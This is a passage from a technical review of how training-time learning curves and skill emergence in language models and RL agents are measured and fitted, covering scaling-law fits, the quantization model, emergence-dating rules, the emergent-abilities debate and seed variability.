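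The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of curve. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small agents at Google DeepMind to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They fitted the best finished agents at each training budget, from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs. These fits are not training-time curves, but they test the straight line over a much longer range than most studies of language models do.

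Straight lines fitted to the agents' Elo ratings, which were calculated by comparing their game scores, predicted the ratings at ten times the largest fitted budget to within 45 points in both games. At 100 times that budget, the predictions were about 80 points too high in both, enough that an agent with the predicted rating would win 61% of comparisons with the real one. Skill may be starting to level off, or the model size, which was also extrapolated, may not have been the best choice for that budget. Lines fitted to the average game score did much worse, and in Craftax the line didn't even match the data used to fit it.

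The pattern also failed in Craftax at smaller budgets. A larger model beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOPs, fell behind at 3 × 10¹⁴, and led again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a change in the agents' behavior. Agents earn rewards for defeating enemies and for entering a dungeon, and fighting is easier to learn. Up to 10¹⁴ FLOPs, nearly all the progress came from fighting. By 3 × 10¹⁴, the agents had learned to reach the dungeon and had largely stopped fighting, which the first level doesn't require. They could then reuse the capacity that had gone into fighting, so a larger network was less of an advantage. The smaller network had also trained on more gameplay for the same compute.

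This explanation is a conjecture, although the agents' success rates at the two tasks fit it. Whatever the cause, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the best results in Craftax do not follow a single log-linear law throughout training, and they doubt that every RL task has a scaling law. A curve fitted to the fighting stage would not help predict results in the dungeon.

### Older work on games

Researchers had seen both shapes in games before anyone fitted them to RL on language models. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots at intervals that grew with compute and played them against each other to get Elo ratings. Each run followed a rough S-shape, from random play up to a plateau.

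Jones modelled the best rating at each level of compute with three straight lines, a flat stretch followed by an incline and another flat stretch. On the incline, ten times the compute added about 500 Elo points, so an agent with twice its opponent's compute would win about two-thirds of the time.

An existing program could play Hex perfectly on these boards, so Jones could fix perfect play at zero Elo instead of estimating the ceiling, as anyone forecasting a language model has to. A straight line with a known ceiling avoids most of the trouble with the LiveCodeBench fits.

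Including the flat stretch at the start in a straight-line fit lowers the slope. In *Scaling Laws for Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Hilton, Tang and Schulman discarded the early part of training before fitting. They also replaced the game score with "intrinsic performance", the smallest amount of training compute that would produce an equally good agent. This gave smooth curves where the game score was irregular. But as Zheng and colleagues point out, a developer can't use a measure defined by compute to predict how well a bigger run will perform.

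### Holding back the latest checkpoints

Both shapes usually match the scores used to fit them, so a developer needs to fit them to the earlier scores and test them on the latest ones. Holding back a random selection would only test how well each curve fills gaps between known scores, which both do well. Khatri and colleagues held back the second half of their longest run, and the same check works on any run that has already covered several doublings.

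The invented S-like run from the discussion of logarithmic fits can serve as an example. It scored 20%, 22%, 26%, 32%, 38%, 42% and 44% as compute doubled from 100 to 6,400 GPU-hours. Suppose the model started at 19%, and fit both shapes to the first five scores only:

| GPU-hours | Line | S-shaped curve | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 41.4% | 41.9% | 42% |
| 6,400 | 46.0% | 43.8% | 44% |

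The S-shaped curve predicts the held-back scores better, but if each score has a random error of 1.3 points, the line's worst miss is only about one and a half times that, so the test favours levelling off but doesn't prove it. After refitting to all seven scores, the line predicts 54% at 25,600 GPU-hours and the S-shaped curve about 45%. An honest forecast would give both numbers and mention that the S-shaped curve did better in the test.

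It makes sense to hold back at least the last doubling of compute. If a team tests at regular intervals, this removes about half the scores, but the rest still cover every earlier doubling. The compute needed to tell a straight line from an S-shaped curve depends on B. A line tangent to the curve at its midpoint overshoots it by 12% of the total gain once compute reaches e^(2/B) times the midpoint. That factor is 2.8 when B is 1.92, but about 30 when B is 0.59, as in the GPU-hour fit for LiveCodeBench. On a curve that slow, holding back one doubling will seldom be enough to tell the two shapes apart.

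A successful test over one doubling supports a forecast of roughly one more, which the developer should update as new checkpoints arrive. The developer should also repeat the S-shaped fit with different cutoffs and, where possible, with both steps and GPU-hours. If the ceiling moves by ten points or stops at the highest value the fit allows, the developer should report it as "not determined".

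## How sudden gains in single skills add up to a smooth curve

The straight line and the S-shaped curve both describe an average over many problems, and readers can infer very little about any one problem from a smooth average. A model can reach the same pass rate by partly succeeding on every problem or by fully succeeding on a few, and its score could have climbed steadily either way.

### Adding up a hundred steps

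Take an invented model that has 100 skills to learn, each worth one point on a test. It learns each skill all at once, so the curve for a single skill is a step from 0% to 100%. The first skill arrives just after 100 GPU-hours and the last at 10,000, with even spacing on a logarithmic scale. Each skill therefore needs about 4.7% more total compute than the one before. The share of skills that the model has learned after C GPU-hours is

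share = ln(C/100) / ln(10,000/100)

This is a straight line in the logarithm of compute, with a slope b of 21.7 points, which is about 15 skills per doubling of compute. The score actually rises in steps, but they are only one point high, and the sampling error on most tests would hide them.

For any other spacing, the share at C is just the proportion of skills whose arrival point lies below C. The curve is steep where many skills arrive close together and flat where few do. If the arrival points cluster around a middle value, the total is S-shaped. It even matches the formula that Khatri and colleagues fit to RL runs if the logarithms of the arrival points follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one:

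share = 1 / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

With Cmid at 1,000 GPU-hours and B = 2, the two spacings compare like this:

| GPU-hours | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills learned, even spacing | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 90 | 100 |
| Skills learned, clustered | 1 | 4 | 14 | 39 | 72 | 91 | 98 | 99 |

Here, a ceiling below 100% means that the training recipe cannot produce some of the skills. If it cannot produce 40 of the 100, the curve levels off at 60%.

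The slope shows how many skills the model gains per doubling of GPU-hours, but not which ones. With even spacing, the model gains 15 skills between 400 and 800 GPU-hours, and the curve would look the same if it had learned all 100 in the opposite order. A developer could forecast 15 more skills from the next doubling without knowing whether they include finding security holes in software. The 15 is also a net figure, so the model might have gained 20 skills and lost five.

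The slope also doesn't show how abruptly each skill improves. Suppose every skill instead improves steadily from 0% to 100% over two doublings of compute, with the starting points still evenly spaced. About 30 skills are improving at any moment, and each adds half a point per doubling. The total still rises by 15 points per doubling, except near the two ends.

### The quantization model

Researchers have used the same idea to explain why pretraining loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, a procedure or some other basic skill, and the model has either learned it or not. Training picks up the most useful quanta first. The last assumption is that the share of predictions that depend on the k-th quantum follows a power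 law:

p(k) ∝ k^(−(α+1))

Suppose too that each prediction depends on at most one quantum, and that learning it cuts the loss on that prediction from b to a. After n quanta, the average loss is

L(n) = a + (b − a) × (sum of p(k) over all k > n) ≈ a + constant × n^(−α)

So the loss follows a smooth power law even though a model learns each quantum all at once. For language models of different sizes, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent α of about 0.083. With α that small, learning the quanta ranked 1,001 to 2,000 reduces the loss about 94% as much as learning those ranked 501 to 1,000. Each doubling of n therefore removes nearly as much loss as the previous one, which is close to the even spacing in the invented example.

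To turn this into a training-time curve, we also have to assume that the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often the training data require it. The n-th quantum then takes n^(α+1) times as long to learn as the first. After S steps the model has learned a number of quanta proportional to S^(1/(α+1)), and the remaining loss shrinks as S^(−α/(α+1)). For model size, Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, so the remaining loss shrinks as N^(−α) for a model with N parameters.

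Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on data built to satisfy it. In a sparse parity problem, a network receives a string of 0s and 1s and must determine whether a few particular positions hold an odd or an even number of 1s. It has to learn from examples which positions count. They mixed 500 of these problems, each using its own three of the same 100 positions, and added extra bits to show which problem applied. The problems' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4, so some were far more common than others. The loss on each problem plateaued and then fell, at a different time for each one. The network generally learned the more common problems first, and the total loss fell smoothly along a power law.

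The pattern was less clear in real text. Michaud and colleagues compared the loss of fully trained Pythia models, a family of open models in several sizes, on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several. They call this second group "polygenic", a term from genetics, meaning that many quanta each help a little. This explanation is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small quanta can reproduce any falling curve. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they acknowledge that it might be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process.

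Michaud and colleagues also looked for quanta directly, by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameters mattered for predicting them. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. On logarithmic axes, group size fell with rank at a slope of −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory but also with many others.

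### Solving the parity problem exactly

The quantization model simply assumes that skills arrive abruptly and that rare ones take longer. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived both from the mathematics of training. Their simplified model already contains the correct function for each parity problem and only has to learn how strongly to use it. That strength is the product of two adjustable numbers, which imitate two layers of a network. While both numbers are small, neither changes much. As one grows, the other grows faster, so the skill starts slowly and then improves in a rush. As a fraction of full strength, it follows

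R(T) = 1 / (1 + (1/r − 1) e^(−cpT))

where T is training time, p is how often the problem appears, r is the fraction of full strength at the start, and c is a constant.

Since p and T appear only as a product, a problem half as common takes twice as long to learn. On a logarithmic time axis, problems with the same r therefore have curves of identical shape, shifted left or right. How sharply a curve rises depends on r. A skill that starts at 1% of full strength needs 2.8 times as much training to reach 90% as to reach 10%, or about one and a half doublings. If it starts at 0.01%, the factor is only 1.6. The "steps" in this theory are therefore quick S-shaped curves. The total loss follows the same power laws that Michaud and colleagues derived.

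A real network also has to learn the parity functions, which slows it down. Nam and colleagues accounted for this delay with one constant, which they set using a network trained on a single problem. The formula then predicted when a two-layer network would start to learn each of five problems. The starting times in a small transformer, the kind of network that language models use, also followed the predicted pattern, in which the network takes about 21 times as long to start learning the fifth problem as the first.

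The two-layer network took longer than predicted to finish learning each problem. Several neurons contributed to each solution, and each neuron followed its own S-shaped curve at its own speed. So even on a task designed to have separate skills, the curve for a single skill was a sum of smaller curves. The theory also depends on the skills not overlapping. This holds for the parity task, where each input belongs to exactly one problem, but very little text involves only one skill.

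### What later studies confirm and dispute

The strongest support from real text comes from *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which reports more than 110 pretraining runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the main run, Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens and recorded its loss on individual validation tokens at successive checkpoints. The loss on a typical token stayed high, dropped over a short stretch of training and then levelled off. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and took the curve's midpoint as the token's learning time.

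The drops had a similar shape whether they came early or late. The learning times followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer later. Combining the average drop with the spread of learning times closely reproduced the rate at which the total loss fell. Michaud and colleagues had worried that some of their sharp drops might be noise, but in three runs with different seeds, the loss on Wang and colleagues' example tokens dropped at similar times.

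Wang and colleagues also used the learning times to choose training data. They gave a small model more of the documents whose tokens were due to be learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and its validation loss fell 11% faster. This is stronger evidence that the learning times are meaningful than a good fit is, because meaningless times would not have helped. However, the method gives each token only one midpoint, even if the token improved in three small drops, so the fits can't show how many tokens are polygenic (learned in several drops).

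Other researchers doubt that skills are independent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. It proposes a "Domino" model, in which learning one skill sets off the next. This model predicts the same exponent for training steps as for model size, which is closer to published results. The paper doesn't present it as a full description either.

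Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, used 91 small tasks to test whether pretrained models learn simple skills before tasks that combine them. One combined task, for example, is to put a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task emerged no earlier than its parts. In the other 22, it emerged before at least one of them, so a model doesn't always need to pass the simpler tests first. Tasks emerged in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical orders). A developer can't tell from the slope of a new run which skills will come next, but can make a reasonable guess from the order in which an earlier model learned them.

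Some recent papers use the quantization model without testing it. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) builds on it to explain why a more expressive type of network should improve faster with scale, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to motivate a scaling law for limited data. These papers show that the theory is convenient, but they don't show that quanta exist.

### The same argument about animals

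Psychologists have argued about averaged learning curves for much longer. According to *Slow or sudden*, a review of the subject, Krechevsky insisted in the 1930s that researchers should study the individual animal. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts Estes's warning in the 1950s that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same average.

Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004) examined records from several kinds of conditioning experiment, in which an animal learns, for example, that a signal predicts food. Individual animals often went abruptly from hardly responding to responding at nearly full strength. They did so at different times, so the group average rose gradually. Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, grants that abrupt individual changes can produce a gradual average. If each animal has the same chance of suddenly learning on every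 trial, say 5%, about half will have learned after 14 trials, and the group average will follow exactly the curve that theories of gradual learning predict.

But Harris's own rats mostly learned gradually. He gave them 360 trials in which a light or sound came before a food pellet, and fitted a curve that could be a step or a slow rise to the response rate of each of 22 rats. On average, a rat took 129 trials to go from 10% to 90% of its final response rate. Individual rats ranged from 7 trials, close to a step, to 357, nearly the whole experiment.

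Harris also showed that averaging records in a certain way can produce a sudden jump even when learning is gradual. He lined up the rats' records at the point where each one changed most abruptly, then averaged them, and the average response rate jumped within a single trial. He got almost the same jump from simulated rats that learned gradually but whose responses varied randomly from trial to trial. This alignment had picked out places where chance made two neighbouring trials very different.

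Anyone who aligns noisy checkpoint scores by the largest jump between neighbours could make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues are less likely to make it because they align tokens by the midpoint of an S-shaped curve fitted to the whole record. But fitting such a curve will produce a midpoint for almost any record, including one with no real transition.

An average learning curve can look the same whether individuals improve suddenly or gradually. *Neurocomputational modeling of rule abstraction and memorization during probabilistic stimulus-reward learning* describes two tasks on which people's average curves were nearly identical. In one task, individuals guessed for many trials and then suddenly solved it, apparently by discovering a rule. In the other, they improved gradually as they memorised the items.

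### Separate skills in a small network

Jumps in overall performance are easier to see when there are only a few skills to learn. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained small transformers on equations whose letters change meaning from one sequence to the next. The equations come from groups, systems in which combining any two elements gives another element, like adding hours on a clock. Each sequence contains up to 200 equations, and the network has to predict how each one ends. Memorising that k combined with b gives i doesn't help, because those letters stand for something else in the next sequence.

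The network can find the answer in several ways. It can copy it from an identical equation earlier in the sequence, or from one with the two letters swapped. It can recognise the identity element, which leaves other elements unchanged (like adding zero hours). It can also rule out answers that related equations have already used. Todd and colleagues built test sets that each required one of these methods and used them to test checkpoints from throughout training.

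The drops in loss matched separate skills. The first sharp drop came when the network learned where the equals signs and commas go. It then learned which letters belonged to the same group. Another sharp drop came when it learned to copy, first from identical equations and then from swapped ones. The stages came in the same order across seeds and training configurations. One attention head, a component that retrieves information from earlier in the text, did nearly all of the copying, which makes copying a very close match for a quantum.

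The skills that came after copying fit the theory less well. The network gradually got better at using the identity element and at ruling out answers, and it improved at both at the same time. Todd and colleagues suggest that the two skills share a mechanism for suppressing wrong answers and build on what the network has already learned. The last skill, chaining several equations together, never got much above 60% on the test set for that skill.

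The total loss in this experiment had visible steps because the network could answer about 90% of the questions in a full-length sequence with one skill, copying. No single skill makes up nearly that share of a large language model's training data, so a similar step would not be visible in the average loss.

### Telling sudden from gradual

Gradual improvement on single problems is therefore a serious possibility, and there is a theoretical case for it in RL too. The simplified model in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* produces a gradual S-shaped curve from a single training problem. If most problems behave like this, the total can be smooth without sudden gains on individual problems.

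To tell which account is right for a given run, a team needs curves for single problems or skills, and it may already have the data. Khatri and colleagues, for example, gave their models 16 attempts at each of 1,000 held-out problems. Suppose a checkpoint scores 50% on such a test. If every problem has a 50% chance of success, about 98% of the problems will have between 4 and 12 correct answers out of 16. If the model has mastered half the problems and can't solve the rest, every problem will have either 0 or 16.

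One checkpoint isn't enough, though, because the problems with 16 correct answers may have been easy from the start, so the team has to follow the problems that changed. A problem that goes from 0 correct answers to 1, 15 and 16 at successive checkpoints looks like a step, while one that goes from 2 to 5, 9 and 13 looks gradual. With 16 attempts, the standard error on one problem can be as large as 12.5 percentage points, so a curve that looks gradual could still consist of two or three smaller steps. A second run with a different seed helps show whether a jump reflects the problem or chance.

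The spacing of the checkpoints also affects how sudden a gain looks. ScaleRL's standard run had a test roughly every 150 GPU-hours, so compute doubled between the first two tests. A skill that took most of a doubling to learn could look like a step there. Near 3,000 GPU-hours, tests were only 5% apart in compute, so the same skill would have looked like a gradual climb over a dozen checkpoints.

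## How the point at which a skill emerges is located

Once a team has a separate curve for a skill, it must then decide which point on the curve marks when the skill emerges. Researchers use several rules, which can give training times that differ by almost a factor of ten on the same curve.

### Four rules on one curve

Take an invented run in which a model learns to answer one question. At each checkpoint, the team records the probability that the model gives the correct answer and the probability of its likeliest wrong answer:

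| GPU-hours | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 | 12,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2% | 3% | 5% | 14% | 37% | 67% | 84% | 90% |
| Likeliest wrong answer | 40% | 40% | 39% | 36% | 30% | 15% | 7% | 4% |

The simplest rule takes the first checkpoint whose score R reaches a threshold τ:

emergence point = min{C : R(C) ≥ τ}

With τ at 80%, the skill emerges at 6,400 GPU-hours. With τ at 50%, it emerges at 3,200.

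Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, used the 80% rule to date when grammar skills emerged in small language models. Each test item pairs two sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, and the model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. In all five kinds of grammar they analysed, accuracy reached 80% earlier on sentences whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text than on the others. They left out skills that never reached 80%.

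Another rule places emergence at the first checkpoint where the correct answer is the model's most likely output. In the invented run this happens at 1,600 GPU-hours, when the correct answer has a probability of only 37% but every wrong answer has a lower one. At this checkpoint, a model that always gives its most likely answer would switch from always wrong to always right, while one that samples answers according to their probabilities would still be wrong most of the time.

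The remaining two rules fit a shape to the whole curve. One fits three connected line segments, for the flat start, the climb and the plateau, and takes the bend between the first two as the point of emergence. With compute on a logarithmic axis, a least-squares fit places this bend at about 670 GPU-hours. The other rule fits an S-shaped curve and uses its midpoint, as Wang and colleagues did for single tokens. The midpoint here is about 2,000 GPU-hours.

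| Rule | Emergence point |
|---|---|
| Bend between line segments | 670 GPU-hours |
| Correct answer is the likeliest | 1,600 |
| Midpoint of an S-shaped fit | 2,000 |
| First checkpoint at 80% or more | 6,400 |

All four dates are valid. The bend marks the start of learning, when the model is still nearly always wrong, while an 80% threshold marks when somebody could begin to rely on the skill. A reader who compares a bend from one study with a threshold from another may wrongly conclude that one model learned faster.

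Some researchers locate the emergence of a skill at the steepest part of its training curve. Which part is steepest depends on whether the horizontal axis is logarithmic or linear. In an invented example, a model gains the most points per doubling of compute between 1,600 and 3,200 GPU-hours, but the most points per GPU-hour between 800 and 1,600.

Threshold rules also tend to give dates that are too early when scores are noisy. Suppose a model's true score stays at 78% for ten checkpoints and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. Each measurement has a 16% chance of reaching an 80% threshold, so there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten will. Requiring several checkpoints in a row above the threshold makes false alarms much rarer.

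### What happens between checkpoints

If a skill is missing at one checkpoint and present at the next, it emerged somewhere between them, so checkpoints a factor of r apart in compute locate the emergence point only to within that factor. Choosing the midpoint of the gap on a logarithmic scale limits the error to a factor of √r, or 41% when compute doubles between checkpoints. The invented scores come from a formula that passes 80% at about 5,100 GPU-hours, so the threshold rule's answer of 6,400 is 25% too high.

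A set of checkpoints can show precisely when late skills emerge but only roughly when early ones do. Each training run in Pythia, a family of open models, has 154 checkpoints: one before training, one at every power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Neighbouring checkpoints differ in compute by a factor of two between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but by less than 1% near the end of training.

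A skill can also emerge before the first checkpoint. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, point out that the earliest OLMo checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens of training. Induction heads had probably formed by then, so the researchers could not use the OLMo models to determine when the heads emerged.

Fitting a smooth curve doesn't pinpoint when a skill emerged between two measurements. Suppose a score is 0% at step 1,000 and 100% at step 2,000. With the steepness B set to 100, an S-shaped curve can match both scores to within one percentage point with its midpoint anywhere from about step 1,050 to step 1,900.

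Fitting a smooth curve also means assuming that nothing unusual happened between the tested checkpoints. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model some simple sums. The worked examples in the prompt had the answers 1, 2 and 3, so the model could either calculate the next answer or continue the sequence with 4. After 2.17 trillion tokens of training, it got 81% of the sums right. At 2.19 trillion it got none right, and at 2.21 trillion it was back to 81.7%. Testing only the first and last of these checkpoints, which are less than 2% apart in training tokens, would have shown almost no change in accuracy.

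Wen and colleagues saw similar swings when they scored the model's probabilities instead of marking answers right or wrong. The swings appeared on tests designed to make a shallow pattern compete with the real task, while scores on ten common datasets stayed stable throughout training, so most benchmark skills probably don't fluctuate like this. When a skill does fluctuate, the first checkpoint above a threshold shows only that the model had the skill at that point, and the model may soon lose it.

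### How a metric can create a jump

Suppose a task takes ten steps and the model has to get every step right. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p¹⁰. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the success rate from 11% to 60%. Longer tasks show a later and steeper rise:

| Accuracy per step | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
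| Ten steps all correct | 11% | 20% | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| Fifty steps all correct | 0.001% | 0.03% | 0.5% | 8% | 61% |

When every step must be correct, the emergence point depends on the length of the task. With a success threshold of 50%, a ten-step task emerges when accuracy per step reaches 93.3%, and a fifty-step task when it reaches 98.6%. If the error per step halves with each fourfold increase in compute, the longer task emerges at about 24 times the compute, even though accuracy per step improves smoothly.

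A pass mark can turn a log-linear trend into a jump. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a hidden score z = a log(s) + b, where s is scale, and a test that gives 1 if z exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. The test result jumps from 0 to 1 at s = e^((τ − b)/a), even though z changes smoothly.

A small test makes such a jump look sharper by hiding the slow start. A model that solves 0.5% of problems has a 61% chance of scoring zero on a 100-problem test, so several early checkpoints could look unable to do a task they were already slowly learning.

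### The mirage argument and the replies

This arithmetic was central to a dispute about "emergent abilities", which large language models had and smaller ones seemed to lack. These abilities reportedly appeared suddenly as models grew, and nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that researchers' choice of metric had produced the jumps. The dispute began with models of different sizes, but the argument applies equally to checkpoints from one run.

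They started from a smooth power law for the loss on each token, which gives a model with N parameters a probability of getting one token right of

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where c is positive and α is negative. Raising p to the power of the answer's length gave curves much like the published jumps. Next they tested GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. The share of exactly correct answers jumped for answers of four or five digits, but the number of wrong tokens per answer fell smoothly. When they used more test problems, even the small models turned out to score above chance.

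Schaeffer and colleagues also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. Over 92% of the claimed cases used exact match or a multiple-choice grade, neither of which gives credit for near misses. The jumps they examined in the LaMDA model family disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer.

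One reply, Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), accepts the arithmetic but disputes its importance. It compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle, whose jumps get higher gradually but whose chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a series of steps to all go right, so the sharp curve is the one that matters to a user. Until a model has solved a task, nobody may know how to break it into parts that improve smoothly.

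*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) questioned whether the jumps disappear when the metric changes. It tested intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, using accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. All three began to improve when pretraining loss fell below a certain level, so the turning point did not depend on which of these metrics was used.

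*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticizes the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen for jumps. The formula divides the range of the scores by the median difference between neighbouring scores. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the range is 85 points and the median difference is 10, which gives 8.5. That is below the cut-off for emergence, even though the last score is 70 points above the one before.

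Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagreed with both camps. They trained 200 small models of each size on addition, changing only the seed, and tested them on longer numbers than those used in training. At many sizes, the models split into those that could do the longer sums and those that could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, apart from one abrupt increase when models first became large enough to learn the method. A researcher who trained one model of each size could see a sudden jump or a gradual rise, depending on the seeds.

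Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they replaced all-or-nothing marking with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, so the marking alone did not cause the split. They also found two groups among 80 copies of a 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They randomly reset part of each copy, then trained it on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored close to zero because they had failed to learn the answer format, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from random guessing among four options. This split mainly reflected whether a copy had learned the format, so it is weaker evidence about sudden gains in knowledge.

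*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and interprets them as evidence of a real reorganisation inside the model. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026), a theoretical paper, is closer to the mirage view. It predicts that jumps under all-or-nothing scores will become gradual under continuous ones, but would count a break in the continuous score as evidence of a genuine discontinuity.

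All-or-nothing scores can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump, so anyone who reports a sudden gain should also check a continuous score. The broader claim that sudden gains disappear under a better metric no longer fits the evidence. But even a jump in a continuous score can't prove a true break, because the score may have risen quickly but continuously between checkpoints.

### The same skill in different runs

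Repeating a training run with different random seeds shows how much the point at which a skill emerges depends on chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracks when simple skills emerge in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. In one task, the model receives a string, followed by the same string without its last token, and must predict that token. The skill counts as present when the model assigns the correct token the highest probability.

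Baherwani and colleagues used binary search to avoid testing all 154 checkpoints of every run. They first checked whether the finished model had the skill. If it did, they tested a checkpoint in the middle, discarded the half of the run that could not contain the emergence point, and repeated. This takes about eight tests. It works only if a model never loses a skill it has gained, which they say they confirmed for their tasks. On the sums that Wen and colleagues used, the search could find the second or third time the skill emerged and miss the first.

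The same skill emerged at very different times in models that differed only in their random seed. Some of the smallest models never learned to repeat the string, while all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models learned earlier on average. In most runs at around 124 million parameters, the model had not learned the harder task of working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

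The correct token's probability also stayed very low until the checkpoint before emergence and then rose sharply, so the rule of taking the most likely output did not create the jump by itself. Baherwani and colleagues traced the sudden rise to attention heads. Each head gives a weight to every earlier token, and a sparse pattern puts nearly all the weight on a few of them. The researchers copied the patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint with the skill into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the gain, which is good evidence that the model had lacked the skill because it had not yet learned the right patterns.

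The need for an attention head to find the few tokens that matter may also explain why the point at which a skill emerges varies so much. Until the head finds them, the model benefits little from searching, and longer inputs make the search harder. In one artificial task with inputs built from blocks of 512 symbols, a small transformer made no progress in 10,000 steps. Nudging its attention towards the right symbols let it start learning almost immediately.

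Each of these emergence points applies to a single question. When Baherwani and colleagues tested several strings in the repetition task, the same model learned to repeat them at different points in training, although it tended to use many of the same attention heads. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters and the skills were simple, so it is unknown how much the emergence point would vary between questions in a frontier model.

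Averages over many questions vary much less. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added 45 new Pythia models to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. The seed changed the model's initial parameters and how the training text was shuffled into batches. Average accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, and at every size it began to improve at around step 1,000. Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers. Both were models with 410 million parameters, and their loss also spiked during training.

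Models trained with different seeds agreed much less on individual answers than on overall benchmark scores. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between seeds was around 0.5 from about step 10,000 to the end of training. On a four-choice test where chance agreement is 25%, two models with this kappa give the same answer to about 63% of the questions. Two runs can therefore have nearly identical benchmark curves while getting different questions right.

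Van der Wal and colleagues also used statistics of the models' parameters to divide each run into phases. For the 160-million-parameter models, the first phase change came at step 2,000 with a standard deviation of zero. Every run changed phase at the same checkpoint, but the neighbouring checkpoints are 1,000 steps away, so the runs may not have changed at exactly the same step. At 410 million parameters, the first change came at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps even after they left out the two outliers.

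### Predicting when induction heads form

Before training begins, researchers can estimate when one mechanism, the induction head, will emerge. This is an attention head that helps a model copy earlier text. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, the head attends to the earlier B and makes the model more likely to predict B next.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider measured copying by giving models a random sequence twice and recording how much attention a head paid to the token it should copy. They fitted three line segments to the best head's score over training and took the first bend as the emergence point. Their 35 models ranged from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Most trained on 1 billion tokens with 30 checkpoints, and six were Pythia models.

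The number of updates before the bend depended on the batch size B (the number of sequences in each update) and the context size C (the number of tokens in each sequence):

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Larger batches and longer contexts both bring the bend forward because the model sees more text in each update. For six combinations, Aoyama and colleagues trained models with three seeds each, which allows a comparison with the formula:

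| Batch size | Context size | Updates predicted by the formula | Average over three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

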